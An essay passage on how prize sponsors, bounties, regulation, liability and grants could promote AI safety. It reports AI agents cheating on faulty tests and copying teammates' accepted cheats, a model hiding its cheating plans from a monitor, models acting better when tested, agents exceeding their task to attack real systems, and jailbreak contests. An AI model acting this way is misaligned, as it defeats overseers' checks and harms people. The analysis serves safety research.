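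Since good measures are scarce, a sponsor can pay for those first. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, did this with SafeBench, which awarded $250,000 in 2025 to eight teams that had built tests of AI safety. One winning test, AgentDojo, checks whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in documents and emails it reads. This seems a good use of a prize, since a poor test does no harm until somebody relies on it.

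### Hidden and repeated tests

Testing an AI model many times is far cheaper than flying a rocket twice. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, a sponsor needs 299 runs without misbehavior, which might take an afternoon. The sponsor can also keep the tests secret, so developers can't train the model on them.

The results depend heavily on how many runs the rules require. The table below shows invented cheating rates for four models. The last column gives each model's chance of completing 20 runs without cheating, if every run carries the same risk.

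| Model | Runs in which it cheats | Chance of 20 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 90% |
| B | 4% | 44% |
| C | 8% | 19% |
| D | 50% | Almost none |

Twenty runs would reliably exclude D, but would let C through about one time in five. The 299-run test would reject A nearly four times in five, even though A's true failure rate is under 1%, because a single failure disqualifies it. A sponsor would do better to run several thousand trials and count the failures. Cheating is also likely to cluster in certain scenarios, so the choice of scenarios may matter more than the number of runs.

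Random tests are also a poor guide to how a model will respond to people who are trying to make it misbehave. A sponsor can test this by paying people to attack the model. In a 2025 contest that Gray Swan, a security startup, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and others, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI models into breaking their rules, for about $170,000 in prizes. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3%, and every model failed at least some of the time. Even a low success rate is a problem because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

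Paying people to attack a system is still useful after it looks safe. When Anthropic opened an improved version of its defence to the public for a week in February 2025, 339 people took part. Four got past all eight levels, one of them using the same method on every level, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. Invited testers had found nothing comparable in the earlier version. The two systems differed, so this doesn't prove that a public test is harder, but a sponsor who had paid out after the private test would have learned less.

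Even when a test is hidden, developers can learn from the results, and after enough rounds a company can tune its model to what the sponsor rewards without ever seeing a question. The sponsor has to keep writing new tests, as the Royal Agricultural Society kept changing its prize categories. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

A contest for AI agents is harder to contain than a vehicle race. In DARPA's desert races, a vehicle that lost its way hit a fence. The OpenAI agents that Amodei described went beyond their task and attacked real systems, so a safety contest for powerful agents could itself be dangerous.

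### Entrants that copy each other's cheating

In most prizes, entrants understand what the sponsor wants, even if they exploit the rules. AI agents now do much of the work in AI development, and they can make a habit of exploiting a loose rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. He gave them programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

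Agents working alone cheated about 7% of the time in the first experiment, but 94% cheated when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even with no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A race rule is more or less the same as that sentence, since it promises the money to whoever passes.

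Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. Vaid's AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. This may be partly because agents learned from the record a method that worked, and not just that cheating was permitted.

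Warnings worked much better when they came early. In one experiment, a lone cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. A warning that came after the system had accepted the cheat still left 82% cheating.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Many of his experiments used a single OpenAI model, he planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. In the networks of 256 agents, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem.

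Still, a prize sponsor can act on this cheaply. It can check a winning entry for cheating before publishing it, because other entrants' agents will read it. It can test agents both alone and in teams, and it can pay entrants who report that a test is broken, so that they earn something for honesty even when they fail the test.

### Paying later, and paying less for mistakes

A sponsor could hold back most of the money until a system has run in ordinary use for a year without a serious incident. Similar periods of use showed the quality of the L Prize lamps. The outside evaluators Amodei wants inside each frontier AI company could record incidents, so the sponsor wouldn't have to rely on the company to report its own failures.

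A year is a short test for rare events, though. A system that averages three serious incidents a year would still have none in about one year out of twenty. Near misses are more common and so more informative. Stanford similarly judged its desert vehicle by how far it drove between human interventions. But a company that records near misses carefully will look worse than one that doesn't, so the rules would also have to reward careful record-keeping. Developers also replace models every few months, so the condition would have to apply to a company's successive models together.

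Penalties for wrong submissions suit bounties well. AI makes it easy to produce fault reports, and the scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge shows that a mild penalty mostly deters hopeless guesses. OpenAI used a simpler rule in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 for previously unknown flaws in one of its openly published models. It limited each team to five findings, which gives teams a reason to submit their best.

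The sponsor has to be careful about what it penalises developers for. Vaid describes earlier work in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it planning to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. A company might respond to penalties similarly. A developer should therefore lose little or nothing for reporting a fault, but a lot if it is found to have hidden a failure in a model it certified as safe.

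### Shares and waiting periods

In theory, giving runners-up a share of the reward reduces rushing, and in the race model it does so by lowering enmity. With two teams and the figures from the earlier illustrative model of racing, giving the loser a quarter of the winner's reward raises safety from 0.50 to 0.67.

But this works only if the share is large relative to the reward for winning. Suppose the lead in AI is worth $30 billion and a sponsor gives the runner-up $100 million. Enmity then falls from 1 to about 0.997, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 49.8%. No likely sponsor could afford a share large enough to matter. The companies could by promising each other part of their profits, but that would invite another antitrust case.

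A waiting period before the award has the same weakness. The Clay Institute's did not slow OpenAI in the race over the Navier–Stokes equations. To affect safety, the wait would have to come before a company releases a model. If releasing early earns a company $1 billion a month, three months of extra testing costs it $3 billion, unless its rivals also wait and nobody loses the lead. Only a law or an agreement can make them all wait, which leads back to the dispute about exemptions.

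Waiting periods could still work for prizes on narrower problems, such as a method for detecting hidden flaws in a model. A team that wants the money and has no product to release loses little by waiting six months while other researchers attack its method.

### Laws, damages and grants instead

The main argument against prizes is that they reward good results without penalizing bad ones. A team that built a poor lunar lander lost its own money. If an AI agent takes down a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss, and the developer's worst outcome in the contest is to win nothing. Entry is also voluntary, so the least careful company can stay out.

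Regulation covers everyone, and its penalties can be far larger than a prize. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not make AI safe, and wanted binding rules that apply before release.

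Amodei wants binding rules too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In November he listed five elements for a law, including audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His company would face these rules, but it might also benefit if smaller rivals found them harder to meet, and Axios expected critics to say so. David Sacks, a prominent investor, compared the idea to the DMV, the American offices where people queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

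Regulation shares some of the difficulties of prizes. Inspectors need an agreed measure of safety as much as judges do, and companies can learn the inspectors' tests. Unlike a prize organizer, a regulator can change the test without breaking a promise, and can act on a danger that nobody listed in advance. But *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which builds on the work of Han and colleagues, warns that punishing unsafe work unconditionally can reduce welfare by suppressing useful innovation.

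Liability would make a company pay for the harm it does, so nobody has to define safety beforehand. It works best when the harm to outsiders is moderate and easy to trace. Amodei worries about a swarm of agents causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage, and its maker could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, so it has a reason to spend far too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help, if any insurer could price the risk.

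Direct funding makes sense when nobody can define success well enough to write the rules for a prize. The UK government's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 for safety research, and later that year launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million. Despite the Challenge Fund's name, both programs pay researchers for work that may fail. Research on why models learn to cheat probably suits direct funding, because a prize would need a test of success and the lack of good tests is part of the problem. Grants also support people who couldn't afford to work unpaid in the hope of a prize. But they do little about the race between companies, because a researcher who finds a better method still has to persuade the companies to spend time using it.
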